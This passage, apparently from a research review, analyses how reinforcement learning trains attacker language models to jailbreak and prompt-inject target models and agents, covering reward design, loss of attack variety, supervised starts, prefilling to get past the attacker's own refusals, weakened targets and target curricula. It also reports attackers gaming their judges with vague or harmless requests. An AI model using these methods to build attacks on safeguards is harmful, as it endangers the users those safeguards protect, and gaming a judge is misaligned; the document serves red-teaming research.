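| Spread after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Spread after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker facing the frozen target narrowed first, so narrowing doesn't require an adapting target. This setup is the closest to Jailbreak-R1 and PsychJail, which also train against targets that don't adapt to the attacks. The two attackers with the full learning rate ended with almost the same spread.

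Halving the learning rate appeared to preserve nearly all the variety after 12 updates, but that attacker had also learned much less. When Tava compared checkpoints where 50% to 60% of attacks succeeded, the average spread was 0.87 with the adapting target, 0.64 with the frozen target and 0.71 with the lower learning rate. Slower training still seems to have reduced variety, though each average covers only a few checkpoints.

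The study concludes that narrowing probably begins between the judge's verdict and the attacker's next set of attacks. In the three new runs, from the first update onward, successful attacks were on average 70% to 93% as far apart as attacks in the full pool. Training then raised the weight of successful attacks without rewarding differences among them. Tava also found that the program had not selected an unusually narrow sample of attacks for each update.

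In the run with an adapting target, the attacker's opening words became much less varied. The most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of attacks over updates 7 to 11, and in 83% to 88% over the last four updates. The attacker largely abandoned other openings even though attacks that used them still succeeded 52% of the time over the last six updates, compared with 62% for the common opening.

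A ten-point advantage is enough to explain this under the formula for the ideal solution. With β at 0.005, it multiplies the common opening's odds by $e^{20}$, or nearly half a billion. Training stopped far short of that, but the objective favoured moving in that direction. The explanation isn't proven, because the attacker may have become better at the common opening by using it more often.

In Tava's three earlier runs, groups with only one success supplied 45% to 66% of the positive advantage in the first three updates but only 2% to 8% in the last three, yet the attackers kept narrowing. A lucky early success may have set each attacker's direction, as in the local-optimum argument for supervised starts, but it can't be the only thing that kept the attacker narrowing.

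Tava notes that the study did not measure whether an update made a fixed set of successful attacks more probable, and that it did not test a different reward. The timing differences are also uncertain because each version was run only once. The runs with the adapting and frozen targets had identical settings until after the second update, but by then their spreads already differed by 0.16.

The measured loss of variety also depends on the diversity measure. A comparison of three-word sequences showed almost no loss in any run, because the attacks shared few exact phrases even at the start. But embedding distance roughly halved over the same period in the two runs with the full learning rate.

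### Adding randomness

An entropy bonus, which rewards less predictable text, might counter this narrowing. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, tested this in AdvGRPO, a GRPO-based system for training attackers and targets. They trained three 14-billion-parameter Qwen attackers against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for 200 steps. The first had no special entropy control. The second used a bonus adapted from *PISmith*. This bonus applied only when entropy was low, and only to the first five tokens, where an attacker usually commits to a tactic. The third used OPEFO, a method that rescales the updates to keep entropy stable.

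| | No entropy control | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |

The bonus increased variety slightly and lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points. OPEFO had very little effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues read a sample of the attacks and found that the first and third attackers nearly always presented the request as fiction. The attacker with the bonus used a wider range of fictional and professional settings, but the researchers considered these superficial variations on one approach.

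*Exponential families from a single KL identity* notes that entropy regularisation is the special case of a KL penalty in which the reference is uniform. Applied to tokens, the entropy bonus therefore pulls the attacker towards choosing every possible token equally often, which would produce gibberish. It does not favour a change of tactic over a change of adjective. When Bullwinkel and colleagues raised the bonus's maximum weight from 0.1 to 0.15, entropy surged and the attacks became incoherent.

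They suggest rewarding the attacker for new strategies or varying its instructions so that it has to change strategy. The diversity reward in Jailbreak-R1 is an attempt at the first. Huang and colleagues tried the second on reasoning tasks, giving a model several suggested solution methods and balancing its progress on them. This improved accuracy over their baselines by up to 13.4 percentage points, though a jailbreak tactic may be harder to specify and recognise than a method for solving an equation.

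Narrow attacks may also make the target's safety training less effective against other styles of attack. After training against AdvGRPO's larger attacker, a target's failure rate fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on one set of harmful requests, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on a collection of older jailbreaks written in a different style. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the attacker's narrow range may explain the difference, but they did not test this by training a target against a more varied attacker.

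### Attackers that begin with imitation

None of the Tava or AdvGRPO attackers began by imitating collected jailbreaks, so bad demonstrations can't have caused their narrowing. A reward based on success would create the same pressure after a supervised start, so demonstrations alone are unlikely to prevent narrowing. The runs don't show whether imitation would reduce, increase or speed up the narrowing.

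Varied demonstrations in a supervised start could make more tactics likely enough to appear during training. But a supervised start also tends to raise initial success, which gives GRPO more informative groups and could make the attacker narrow its tactics sooner. If the fine-tuned attacker is the reference for a strong KL penalty, the mix of tactics in the demonstrations should persist. With a weak penalty, the mix mainly affects which tactics the attacker tries.

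Tava's results are some evidence that an early majority need not last when the penalty is weak. Across the three original runs, hypothetical framing rose from 7–8% of attacks in the first three updates to 41–74% in the last three. Likewise, a family that appears often enough and works better might overtake the one that dominates a supervised start.

The AdvGRPO experiments also help separate the effect of imitating attacks from the effect of removing refusals. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a Qwen model of the same size that had been trained not to refuse but had not been taught any attack strategy. It succeeded on 22.5% of goals in a single turn, about the same as the ordinary model's 23.3%. AdvGRPO training raised the ordinary model's success rate to 79.1%. If a supervised start makes an attacker much more effective before exploration, fewer refusals alone probably do not explain the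 gain.

Another attacker in the study, a reasoning model that initially scored 0% on the same goals, also reached 79.1% without imitation. It received extra rewards for writing a faithful, coherent attack and for committing to the task in its reasoning, so it could learn before its first success. Developers can therefore sometimes overcome the zero-reward problem without demonstrations, but the study doesn't report how varied this model's attacks were.

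A direct test would run the same reinforcement learning from an ordinary model and from a fine-tuned one, with several seeds for each. It should report absolute diversity as well as the share retained. Suppose the ordinary model starts with an average embedding distance of 0.22, fine-tuning raises this to 0.30, and reinforcement learning brings both attackers down to 0.15. The first retains 68% of its diversity and the second only 50%, yet they end up equally diverse. The comparison should also match the attackers on success rate, since an attacker that has learned less will often look more diverse.

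## How much the final attacker depends on its start

The comparison between Jailbreak-R1 and Jailbreak-R1-Zero comes close to such a test. Guo and colleagues trained both attackers from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the same reinforcement learning, but gave only Jailbreak-R1 a supervised start. Jailbreak-R1's ASR averaged 65.2% over eight targets, against 55.9% for Jailbreak-R1-Zero. Reinforcement learning rewarded both attackers for variety throughout, so any difference in variety arose despite those rewards.

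### The stages both attackers went through

Reinforcement learning began with an exploration stage. The attacker made one pass through 1,000 goals and wrote six attacks for each, but no target answered them. A small classifier decided whether each attack still pursued its goal. An attack that did so earned one point plus a diversity reward between 0 and 1:

$$R_{\text{explore}}(y) = \begin{cases} 1 + \dfrac{\mathrm{rank}(y)}{m-1} & \text{if } y \text{ is on goal} \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

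Here $m$ is the number of on-goal attacks in the group. The training program ranks these attacks from least to most distinctive, starting from 0. Distinctiveness combines self-BLEU with embedding similarity to the other on-goal attacks. The published formula averages self-BLEU but sums embedding similarity, so differences in meaning probably count for more than differences in wording.

If three of the six attacks are on goal and earn 1, 1.5 and 2, their advantages are 0.31, 0.93 and 1.56, while the three off-goal attacks each get −0.93. Training therefore reinforces even the least distinctive on-goal attack. Once all six are on goal, the advantages range from −1.46 to 1.46, and training discourages the three attacks that most resemble the others.

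This stage avoids the zero-reward problem because no attack has to succeed. But ranks don't reflect the size of the differences, so six near-copies receive the same set of rewards as six very different attacks. The ranking also compares only attacks on the same goal, so an attacker that reused the same six tactics for every goal could score as well as one that used a hundred.

The next stage used about 5,000 goals. A successful attack earned one point plus the diversity reward, and a failed attack earned nothing. To make early success easier, Guo and colleagues weakened the target by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful questions and answers. They saved a version after each of three passes, and the attacker faced the weakest version first.

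The diversity reward has the most influence in this stage when many attacks succeed. If all six succeed, plain GRPO produces no signal, but the ranking still gives advantages of up to 1.46. If only one succeeds, its advantage is always $\sqrt{5}$, or 2.24, because a larger reward raises the group's standard deviation in the same proportion. The diversity reward therefore can't reduce the size of the update towards a lucky first success, which is when an attacker is most likely to get stuck on one tactic.

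### Success and variety with and without the start

Guo and colleagues tested both attackers on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests.

| Target | ASR with start | ASR without | Diversity with start | Diversity without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76.5% | 71.0% | 0.978 | 0.869 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 53.5% | 0.987 | 0.863 |
| Claude 3.5 | 36.0% | 31.0% | 0.983 | 0.837 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 47.0% | 30.5% | 0.987 | 0.870 |
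| Llama 2-7B | 65.5% | 53.0% | 0.970 | 0.862 |
| Llama 3-8B | 58.5% | 42.0% | 0.956 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.5% | 76.0% | 0.974 | 0.861 |
| Vicuna-7B | 89.5% | 91.5% | 0.968 | 0.871 |

The attacker with the supervised start had a higher ASR on every target except Vicuna-7B, an early open model that both attackers broke about nine times in ten. The scores come in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 test goals and therefore a standard error of roughly 3 to 5 points for each gap. The gaps on Vicuna, GPT-3.5 and Claude could easily be chance, but the 16.5-point gaps on Gemini and Llama 3 probably aren't.

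Those standard errors cover only the choice of goals and the randomness of individual attacks, not random variation between training runs. That variation affects all eight targets at once because the same two attackers produced every score. Guo and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars. Tava's three runs of a single recipe ended with ASR@1 ranging from 0.58 to 0.85, although some of that spread came from testing on only 26 goals.

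Results from DialTree, which trains attackers for multi-turn conversations, also suggest caution. Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues kept the supervised start fixed and varied the number of goals used in reinforcement learning. Against GPT-4o, the ASR was 54.5% with 100 goals, 77.5% with 200, 51% with 500 and 59.5% with 1,200. They suspect that the extra goals added noise, but the uneven pattern could also reflect differences between runs. Diversity rewards can also make training less predictable. When *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) added one, some attackers became more varied and more successful on unfamiliar goals, but other runs collapsed.

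The difference in diversity is more consistent. The diversity score averages 0.975 with the supervised start and 0.864 without it, and the two ranges don't overlap. The score combines word overlap and similarity of meaning, much like the reward both attackers trained on. Even with that reward, the Zero version was less diverse than AutoDAN-Turbo, an earlier system that builds its own library of strategies and averaged 0.918.

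Jailbreak-R1-Zero did need fewer attempts per success, 1.72 against 2.05 with a limit of five, but this may only be because it broke fewer of the difficult goals. If the ASR also counts goals broken within five attempts, then out of 100 goals Jailbreak-R1-Zero would break about 56 in 96 attempts, and Jailbreak-R1 about 65 in 134. If Jailbreak-R1 broke the same 56 goals just as quickly, the extra nine would have taken about four attempts each, which is possible under the limit. Comparing the attackers only on goals that both broke would show whether Jailbreak-R1-Zero was faster.

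Both attackers may also have trained on some of the test goals, because the training pool included 397 HarmBench goals. This could have inflated both scores, though it doesn't obviously favour either attacker.

The targets are also old by 2026 standards, and later results for Jailbreak-R1 are much lower. When Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues tested it on HarmBench against 12 mostly newer targets, its ASR averaged about 15%. It scored 27% on GPT-4o and 5% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, far below its original results on the same models, so newer targets can't fully explain the drop. The retest allowed one attempt and counted only answers that received the judge's highest harmfulness score. It didn't include Jailbreak-R1-Zero, so it's unclear whether the nine-point advantage would remain under stricter scoring.

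### Whether the start prevents local optima

Guo and colleagues also measured the attackers after each stage and found that the supervised start substantially raised both success and variety, while later training raised success but reduced variety. An attacker that had the supervised start but skipped the exploration stage ended only slightly less varied than the full version. Jailbreak-R1-Zero, which had the exploration stage but no supervised start, ended 10.7% less varied than the full version. The supervised start therefore seems to have contributed more to the final variety than the exploration stage, which was designed to reward variety.

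Guo and colleagues conclude that an attacker without jailbreak knowledge tends to get stuck in a local optimum, where it repeats whatever already works. That is plausible, but the Zero version may instead have started with less variety. If reinforcement learning then reduced variety by a similar amount in both attackers, the Zero version would end with less even if it never got stuck.

The KL penalty could preserve such a difference. If each attacker's reference policy came from its own earlier training, the penalty would keep Jailbreak-R1 close to a varied starting point and the Zero version close to a narrower one.

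Measuring how much variety the Zero version loses from its own starting point would help separate these explanations, and so would repeating the runs. If different runs settled on different narrow sets of tactics, the likely cause would be early luck, as in the local-optimum account. If every run settled on the same set, the cause would more likely be the base model's tendencies or the reward itself.

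It is also unclear what the Zero version skipped. According to the main text, it skipped only the supervised start, but an appendix attributes the attacker's efficiency to omitting a "preheating step", which sounds more like the exploration stage. If it skipped both, the nine-point gap measures their combined effect.

### What the missing stage would have taught

Even if the gap persisted over many runs, it wouldn't show which part of the supervised start caused it. The demonstrations gave Jailbreak-R1 new tactics, but they also gave it practice in complying and in writing a plan before each attack, and they added 500 training updates.

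PsychJail's attacker dropped much further without its supervised start, by 26.5 percentage points, but that comparison has the same ambiguity. *SABER* (2026), a study of attacks on robots, suggests that the supervised start helps by giving the attacker practice with the procedure. Its targets are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The attacker, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, uses editing tools to alter the instruction so that the robot fails. The demonstrations for its supervised start came from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini using the same tools.

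Without an attack, the robot model completed 96.7% of its tasks. An attacker trained only by GRPO reduced this to 88.0%, and one that also had a supervised start reduced it to 80.0%. The gap between the two attackers is 8.0 percentage points when calculated from the table, although the text gives 5.8%. Judging by the test design, there were only 60 task attempts, so the gap amounts to about five failures and could well be chance.

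The attackers' behaviour differed more clearly. The one without a supervised start changed about 12 characters per attempt, compared with 76 for the one with it. *SABER* concludes that the first attacker kept making small edits with little effect because it hadn't discovered how to use the tools effectively. This behaviour fits a lack of practice with the procedure at least as well as a lack of knowledge about what confuses robots.

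### How many demonstrations and how much training

The number of demonstrations varies widely between recipes. The attacker in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) learned to imitate the human side of 38,961 conversations in which people had tried to provoke language models. DialTree used 397 conversations, about a hundredth as many.

DialTree's supervised stage was also short. It made two passes over the demonstrations in batches of 32, which is about 25 updates, compared with 500 for Jailbreak-R1. DialTree's attacker still did well after reinforcement learning, so a few hundred demonstrations can be enough. The recipes also differ in their base models, targets and reinforcement learning, so we can't determine the best number of demonstrations by comparing their results.

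DialTree's success rate right after imitation poorly predicted its final success rate on individual targets. The fine-tuned attacker succeeded 22% of the time against OpenAI's o3-mini and 51% against Llama-3.1-8B. After reinforcement learning, these rates rose to 86.5% and 81.5%. These figures come from one attacker tested on several targets, so they don't show which of several fine-tuned attackers would be best to train further.

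Better evidence on that question comes from mathematics. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning (GRPO), which they ran at least four times for each recipe. In one set of experiments with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scores after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in final scores.

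Longer fine-tuning often improved the attacker's score before reinforcement learning without improving its score afterwards. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's initial score kept improving for up to four passes through the same examples, but its final score levelled off after two. Fine-tuning a Qwen3 model substantially raised its initial score but lowered its final one. Using more examples wasn't always better either, since in most experiments two passes through half the examples beat one pass through all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

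The choice of examples also mattered. Models fine-tuned on the shortest solutions improved quickly, but then gained less from reinforcement learning than models fine-tuned on a random selection. Kang and colleagues point out that short solutions are easier to learn and closer to what the model would already write. Jailbreak-R1's demonstrations may have the same drawback, because the base model rewrote them in its own style. Easy examples help preserve the model's existing abilities, but the model may learn less that is new from them.

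Studies of software vulnerability detection, where a model looks for security flaws in code, found a similar pattern. In *From SFT to RL* (2026), GRPO performed much worse without any supervised fine-tuning. But as the number of passes over the fine-tuning data grew, GRPO improved the model less and eventually made it worse. The share of problems solved within eight attempts also fell sharply, which suggests that the model explored less. *VULPO* (2025) used only a few passes to avoid limiting exploration.

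Other work finds that a better start leads to a better final model. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025), a study of models that solve mathematics problems involving images, reports a strong positive correlation between scores before and after reinforcement learning. Its experiments varied the kind and quality of demonstrations, while many of Kang and colleagues' experiments varied the length of training on similar data. Higher scores may reflect real ability if they come from better demonstrations, but overtraining if they come from repetition. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of AI agents that search for information, still considers the best length for the supervised stage an open question.

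### Choosing which fine-tuned attacker to train further

Kang and colleagues found two better predictors of the final result. One is the loss on examples kept out of the fine-tuning data, which rises when a model starts to memorise. The other is Pass@64, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. The table shows how well each predictor ranked the fine-tuned models by their final performance, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

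| What varied in fine-tuning | Model | First-attempt score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3-8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral 12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can't fairly compare models trained on different kinds of examples, because each set has its own style and difficulty. Pass@64 can.

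The equivalent for an attacker is ASR@64. If the attacker makes $n$ attempts on a goal and $c$ of them succeed, an unbiased estimate of its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \bigg/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With two successes in 256 attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 44%, even though a single attempt succeeds less than 1% of the time.

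Two hypothetical attackers show why this measure could be useful.

| | Attacker A | Attacker B |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 40% on half the goals, 0% on the rest | 10% on every goal |
| ASR@1 | 20% | 10% |
| ASR@64 | 50% | over 99% |
| Informative groups of six | 47% | 47% |

Attacker B could well be stronger than A after reinforcement learning, although a developer who chose by ASR@1 would pick A. B has as many informative groups as A, and they cover every goal, while A gets no signal from half the goals.

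ASR@64 is less trustworthy than Pass@64 because judging an attack is harder than checking a mathematical answer. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of failed attempts as successes, there is a 47% chance of at least one false success in 64 failed attempts on the same goal. A developer would need a strict judge and should probably recheck the successes, especially on goals with only one or two successes.

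The test can also require many queries. With 256 attempts on each of 200 goals, it would take 51,200, more than the roughly 30,000 attacks that Jailbreak-R1 wrote during its success stage. For a training run that small, a developer might learn more by running the reinforcement learning from each candidate start.

A high ASR@64 doesn't guarantee varied tactics, since one tactic could succeed on every goal. More varied demonstrations may help. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), models learned mathematics from either one correct solution per problem or an average of 23. Models fine-tuned on the larger set solved more problems within 8 or 32 attempts than models trained with reinforcement learning, whether or not the latter had first been fine-tuned on single solutions. Jailbreak-R1 had roughly one demonstration per goal, so several different attacks on each goal might be a better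 use of a fixed budget than more goals. The mathematics results may not carry over, because a jailbreak that worked once can stop working, while a correct solution stays correct.

### The base model's own ability

The final attacker also depends on the general ability of its base model. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They first fine-tuned the attackers on nearly 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. The attackers then followed four existing jailbreak methods, revising their attacks in response to feedback, but were not trained with reinforcement learning.

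An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The correlation was strongest for the social science questions. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may draw on psychological insight and persuasion, though they note that the correlation doesn't establish this.

Success also depended on the gap in ability between attacker and target. If $a$ and $t$ are their MMLU-Pro scores as fractions, the fitted curve, using the median across targets, is

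$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ASR}) = 1.73\,\big[\mathrm{logit}(a) - \mathrm{logit}(t)\big] - 0.79, \qquad \mathrm{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The attack success rate (ASR) here counts a goal as broken if any of up to 25 attempts succeeds, and uses the best of the methods tested. An attacker as capable as its target would break about 31% of goals. If the attacker's capability score were 45% and the target's were 62%, the attacker would break about 12%.

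The curve roughly shows how much the supervised start helped Jailbreak-R1. On this curve, an attacker's MMLU-Pro score would have to rise from 45% to about 51% for its ASR to increase from 55.9% to 65.2%. That is a moderate difference between models, so a developer might gain as much by choosing a better base model as by collecting demonstrations. This comparison is only illustrative, because the curve describes attackers that follow instructions without specialised training.

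Panfilov and colleagues warn that a weaker model might learn to attack much better than its general ability suggests. DialTree's attacker appears to be such a model, because reinforcement learning improved its results against Claude 4 Sonnet more than any plausible change in its general knowledge could explain. The curve also fits some targets badly. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their MMLU-Pro scores, probably because of their safety training.

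A more capable base model may need the supervised start less, but the evidence is indirect. Removing it weakened PsychJail's 3-billion-parameter attacker more than Jailbreak-R1's 7-billion-parameter one, and Tava's 14-billion-parameter attackers learned well without it. The three recipes also differ in many other ways, so the pattern can't clearly be attributed to size. *VULPO* makes the same argument for vulnerability detection, saying that relatively small models often produce too few informative attempts when training begins with reinforcement learning.

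The target's robustness also matters, since highly robust models can cause the zero-reward problem described in *Climbing the Hill*. A base model that manages without demonstrations on an easy target could still need them on a hard one. One could test this by training small and large attackers, with and without a supervised start, against both easy and hard targets, and repeating each combination several times.

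## Starting without a collected jailbreak set

Some developers have no suitable jailbreaks for the attacker to imitate, or only old ones that current models refuse. Others don't want known tactics to shape what the attacker tries. Both groups can still avoid the zero-reward problem, because imitation is only one way to remove its causes. An attacker gets no reward if it refuses its task, writes output the training program can't parse, strays from the goal, or faces a target that never complies. The main alternatives to collected jailbreaks address different failures and get their tactics from different sources.

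| Alternative | Failures it mainly removes | Where the tactics come from |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the attacker's own outputs | Refusals and unreadable outputs | The attacker's existing habits |
| Detailed instructions and credit for format | Unreadable outputs and weak early attacks | A larger model's suggestions |
| Easier targets first | Resistance by the target | Whatever worked on the easier targets |
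| Self-play against improving defenders | Resistance by the target | Undisclosed in the best-known case |

### Fine-tuning on the attacker's own outputs

*SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained attackers that plan a whole conversation in advance. The attacker reads a goal and writes a numbered list of up to seven messages, which the program sends to the target one at a time. Only the target's last answer counts. Because the attacker never sees the replies, it only has to search through lists of messages, not every way a conversation might unfold.

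Many safety-trained models refuse to write such a list, while less protected ones often get the format wrong. The researchers addressed both problems by starting the model's answer with the first list number. Models usually refuse in their opening words, so one whose answer already looks like a list tends to continue it. The researchers collected ten such outputs for each training goal, or about 4,160 in total. The goals were 80% of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. They then fine-tuned the same model on these outputs without filtering or correcting them, and it learned to write the lists without being given the first number.

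This stage teaches the attacker very little about how to attack. Let $b$ be the supplied opening and $c$ the model's continuation. Fine-tuning increases

$$\log \pi_\theta(b, c \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(b \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, b)$$

If $c$ is an ordinary sample from the original model $\pi_0$, the average gradient of the second term is zero when training begins:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi_0}\big[\nabla \log \pi_0(c \mid x,b)\big] = \sum_c \nabla \pi_0(c \mid x,b) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

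So on average, the first update only makes the opening more likely. Later updates may also favour the outputs that happened to be sampled, but the model could already produce every tactic in the data. In Jailbreak-R1's supervised start, by contrast, the model had a collected jailbreak in its context while it wrote each demonstration.

Feng, Liu and colleagues tested the stage by leaving it out for one attacker, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model from Meta. The model kept refusing throughout reinforcement learning and never learned to attack. When the stage was included, it learned steadily, and its ASR@1 averaged 60.9% over three targets on AdvBench and 53.0% on HarmBench, which was not used in training.

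The failed run shows that refusals alone can stop training. Describing the task as a safety evaluation didn't help this model, although Tava's larger Qwen attackers rarely refused under similar instructions. The researchers report this comparison for only one model, so it's unclear whether their own Qwen attackers needed the stage too.

Fine-tuning on its own outputs doesn't keep the attacker on goal or help it overcome the target's resistance. SEMA leaves both to the reward. A language model scores the target's last answer from 0 to 1 for alignment with the goal ($a$), risk ($r$) and detail ($d$), and the attacker also earns a point for a readable list ($f$):

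$$R = \frac{a\,(r+d)}{2} + f$$

Multiplying by $a$ ensures that a dangerous answer to some other question earns little. When the researchers removed this factor, the average ASR@1 of a Qwen attacker fell from 67.5% to 50.4%. When they rewarded any answer without a refusal phrase, the attacker learned to ask harmless questions, and its ASR fell to zero.

Because the scores are graded, attacks can earn different rewards before any of them fully succeeds. Some of those differences may be noise, since a refusal that scores slightly higher isn't necessarily closer to compliance. Among the examples the researchers gave the scoring model, one refusal earns 0.075 by the formula (leaving out $f$) and another earns 0.04, because the first scores slightly higher for alignment and detail. If the target refused every attack in a group, GRPO would enlarge such gaps into full-sized advantages.

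Once an attacker can earn some reward, it may learn more from a more resistant target. The Llama attacker trained against an 8-billion-parameter model had an average ASR@1 of 75.9% on AdvBench and 65.8% on HarmBench, compared with 60.9% and 53.0% when trained against a 3-billion-parameter model. However, training against the larger model also used groups of 28 attacks instead of 8, so group size may explain some of the improvement.

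SEMA's effect on variety is harder to judge because the researchers didn't measure how varied the attacks were within a run. They didn't use a KL penalty, so nothing held the attacker to its original mix of tactics. From reading examples, they report that repeated runs with the same models could settle on different approaches. This suggests that chance early in training influences which tactics come to dominate, even when no demonstrations favour any of them.

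### Detailed instructions and credit for format

A developer can suggest tactics in the attacker's instructions instead of teaching them through fine-tuning. NVIDIA researchers took this approach in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*. They wanted an attacker that could pursue any goal described in plain language, including goals it had never trained on. The attacker was Qwen3-8B, an ordinary chat model with safety training.

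For each goal, a much larger Qwen model wrote up to 100 examples of the forbidden behaviour and 20 general ways to disguise a request. Each instruction to the attacker combined one example with one disguise, so a single goal could yield up to 2,000 instructions. The training set contained 36,220 instructions. The larger model needed only a description of the goal, so a developer can produce instructions for a new goal in the same way.

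With these instructions, the untrained attacker succeeded in 33.89% of attempts on the kinds of goal used in training. At that rate, if every goal were equally hard, about 87% of groups of five would be informative. The zero-reward problem therefore hardly arose, so the experiment doesn't show whether detailed instructions would be enough against a target that refuses every early attack.

The reward also depended on format. An output that the program couldn't parse earned −0.2, a parseable attack that failed earned 0, and a successful one earned 1. Suppose three of five outputs can't be parsed and the other two parse but fail. GRPO gives the parseable ones an advantage of 1.22 and the others −0.82, so the attacker learns the format even though no attack worked. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a penalty of 0.02 would work as well as one of 0.2 in such a group.

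The size of the penalty matters more once attacks begin to succeed. In a group with one success, two readable failures and two unreadable outputs, the advantages are 1.96, −0.27 and −0.71, so training discourages unreadable outputs more strongly than readable failures. DialTree did not penalize bad formatting directly.

Reinforcement learning raised the attacker's average ASR from 33.89% to 85% on familiar kinds of goal, but only from 20.87% to 29.35% on unfamiliar ones, such as getting the target to write malware or code that refers to non-existent software packages. The scoring methods also differed, with a language model applying a checklist to the familiar goals, much as in training, and separate rule-based detectors judging the unfamiliar ones. The smaller gain is probably a better guide to how the attacker would do on a new problem.

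The researchers had chosen that attacker for its results on familiar goals. Another attacker, trained against a different target, reached 37.8% on the unfamiliar ones. Success on some unfamiliar goals also peaked before training ended, which they take as a sign of overfitting to the training goals. All these results come from single runs.

Successful attacks from the untrained model were, on average, only slightly more diverse than those from the best trained attackers. The instructions probably preserved much of the variety during training, since each one suggested its own example and disguise, and the attacker tended to use them. This supports the idea of varying the instructions to prevent mode collapse, which Bullwinkel and colleagues proposed but didn't test. It also means that the attacker's variety depends on the larger model's list of disguises, because the instructions don't make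 a tactic missing from that list any more likely to appear.

In early experiments with a single goal and a rule-based detector as the judge, an attacker could also learn to repeat an example from its instructions. Another attacker learned to make a vague request for a script, because the detector counted any code as malware. The researchers saw little of this behaviour after they switched to many goals and checklist judges.

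Adding a diversity reward improved some of these attackers and ruined others. Where it helped, the attacks became more varied than even the untrained model's, though they succeeded slightly less often on familiar goals. In the setting that had worked best without the reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded even on familiar goals. The researchers couldn't explain the collapse and had too little computing time to investigate.

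The design of this diversity reward may be part of the problem. The reward is higher when a new attack is less similar to a fixed set of attacks from the untrained model, so an attacker could score well by writing the same unusual text every time. Jailbreak-R1 instead compares each attack with others in its group, and gives no diversity reward if the attack no longer pursues its goal. The reward for success may also have been too small. An appendix lists it as 0.2, not 1, in these runs, and if that isn't a misprint, the diversity reward could easily have outweighed it.

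### Easier targets first

Neither self-tuning nor better instructions will help if the target refuses everything the attacker can write. The developer can instead begin with a target that sometimes complies. Jailbreak-R1's weakened targets served this purpose, but the developer must be able to fine-tune the target to make them, which rules out many commercial models. A weakened copy may also comply with crude attacks that the original would refuse.

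RL-Hammer, an earlier method for prompt injection, trains the attacker against an easy target and a hard one at the same time. It can work well when the hard target isn't too hard. Against GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, RL-Hammer reached an ASR@1 of 86%, not far below *PISmith* and far above ordinary GRPO. *PISmith* gave all three methods the same attacker prompts, so the prompts can't explain these gaps.

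*PISmith* uses a single target but makes more of rare successes. Let $\bar r$ be a group's mean reward and $\tau$ a threshold below which rewards count as scarce. The method calculates

$$u = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\tau - \bar r}{\tau}\right), \qquad m = 1 + (m_{\max} - 1)\,u$$

and multiplies the advantage of every successful attack by $m$. If the mean reward is half the threshold and $m_{\max}$ is 3, each success counts double. The weight of the randomness bonus rises with $u$ in the same way, but the bonus switches off once the attacker's output is random enough. This bonus takes the place of the KL penalty, so no reference policy holds the attacker to its starting point.

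When Yin and colleagues trained attackers against GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, RL-Hammer and *PISmith* both finished with an ASR of 0% on each model. Adding an easy target didn't help RL-Hammer, presumably because only the easy target ever produced a reward, so training had no reason to favour attacks that might also work on the hard one.

They solved this by training one attacker, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, against a sequence of increasingly robust targets. Each stage starts from the attacker that the previous stage produced and uses the same instructions, training tasks and reinforcement learning method (*PISmith*). The instructions state the objective but don't suggest a tactic.

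The researchers used AgentDyn, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out everyday tasks while the attacker plants instructions in the material the agent reads. They trained on the 180 cases that involve GitHub and tested on all 560, which also cover shopping and daily life. The table shows ASR@10 for each training sequence.

| Targets in training | Tested on Luna | Tested on Terra |
|---|---|---|
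| The tested model only | 0% | 0% |
| The tested model and an easy one together (RL-Hammer) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 1.4% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 87.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | not reported | 1.6% |
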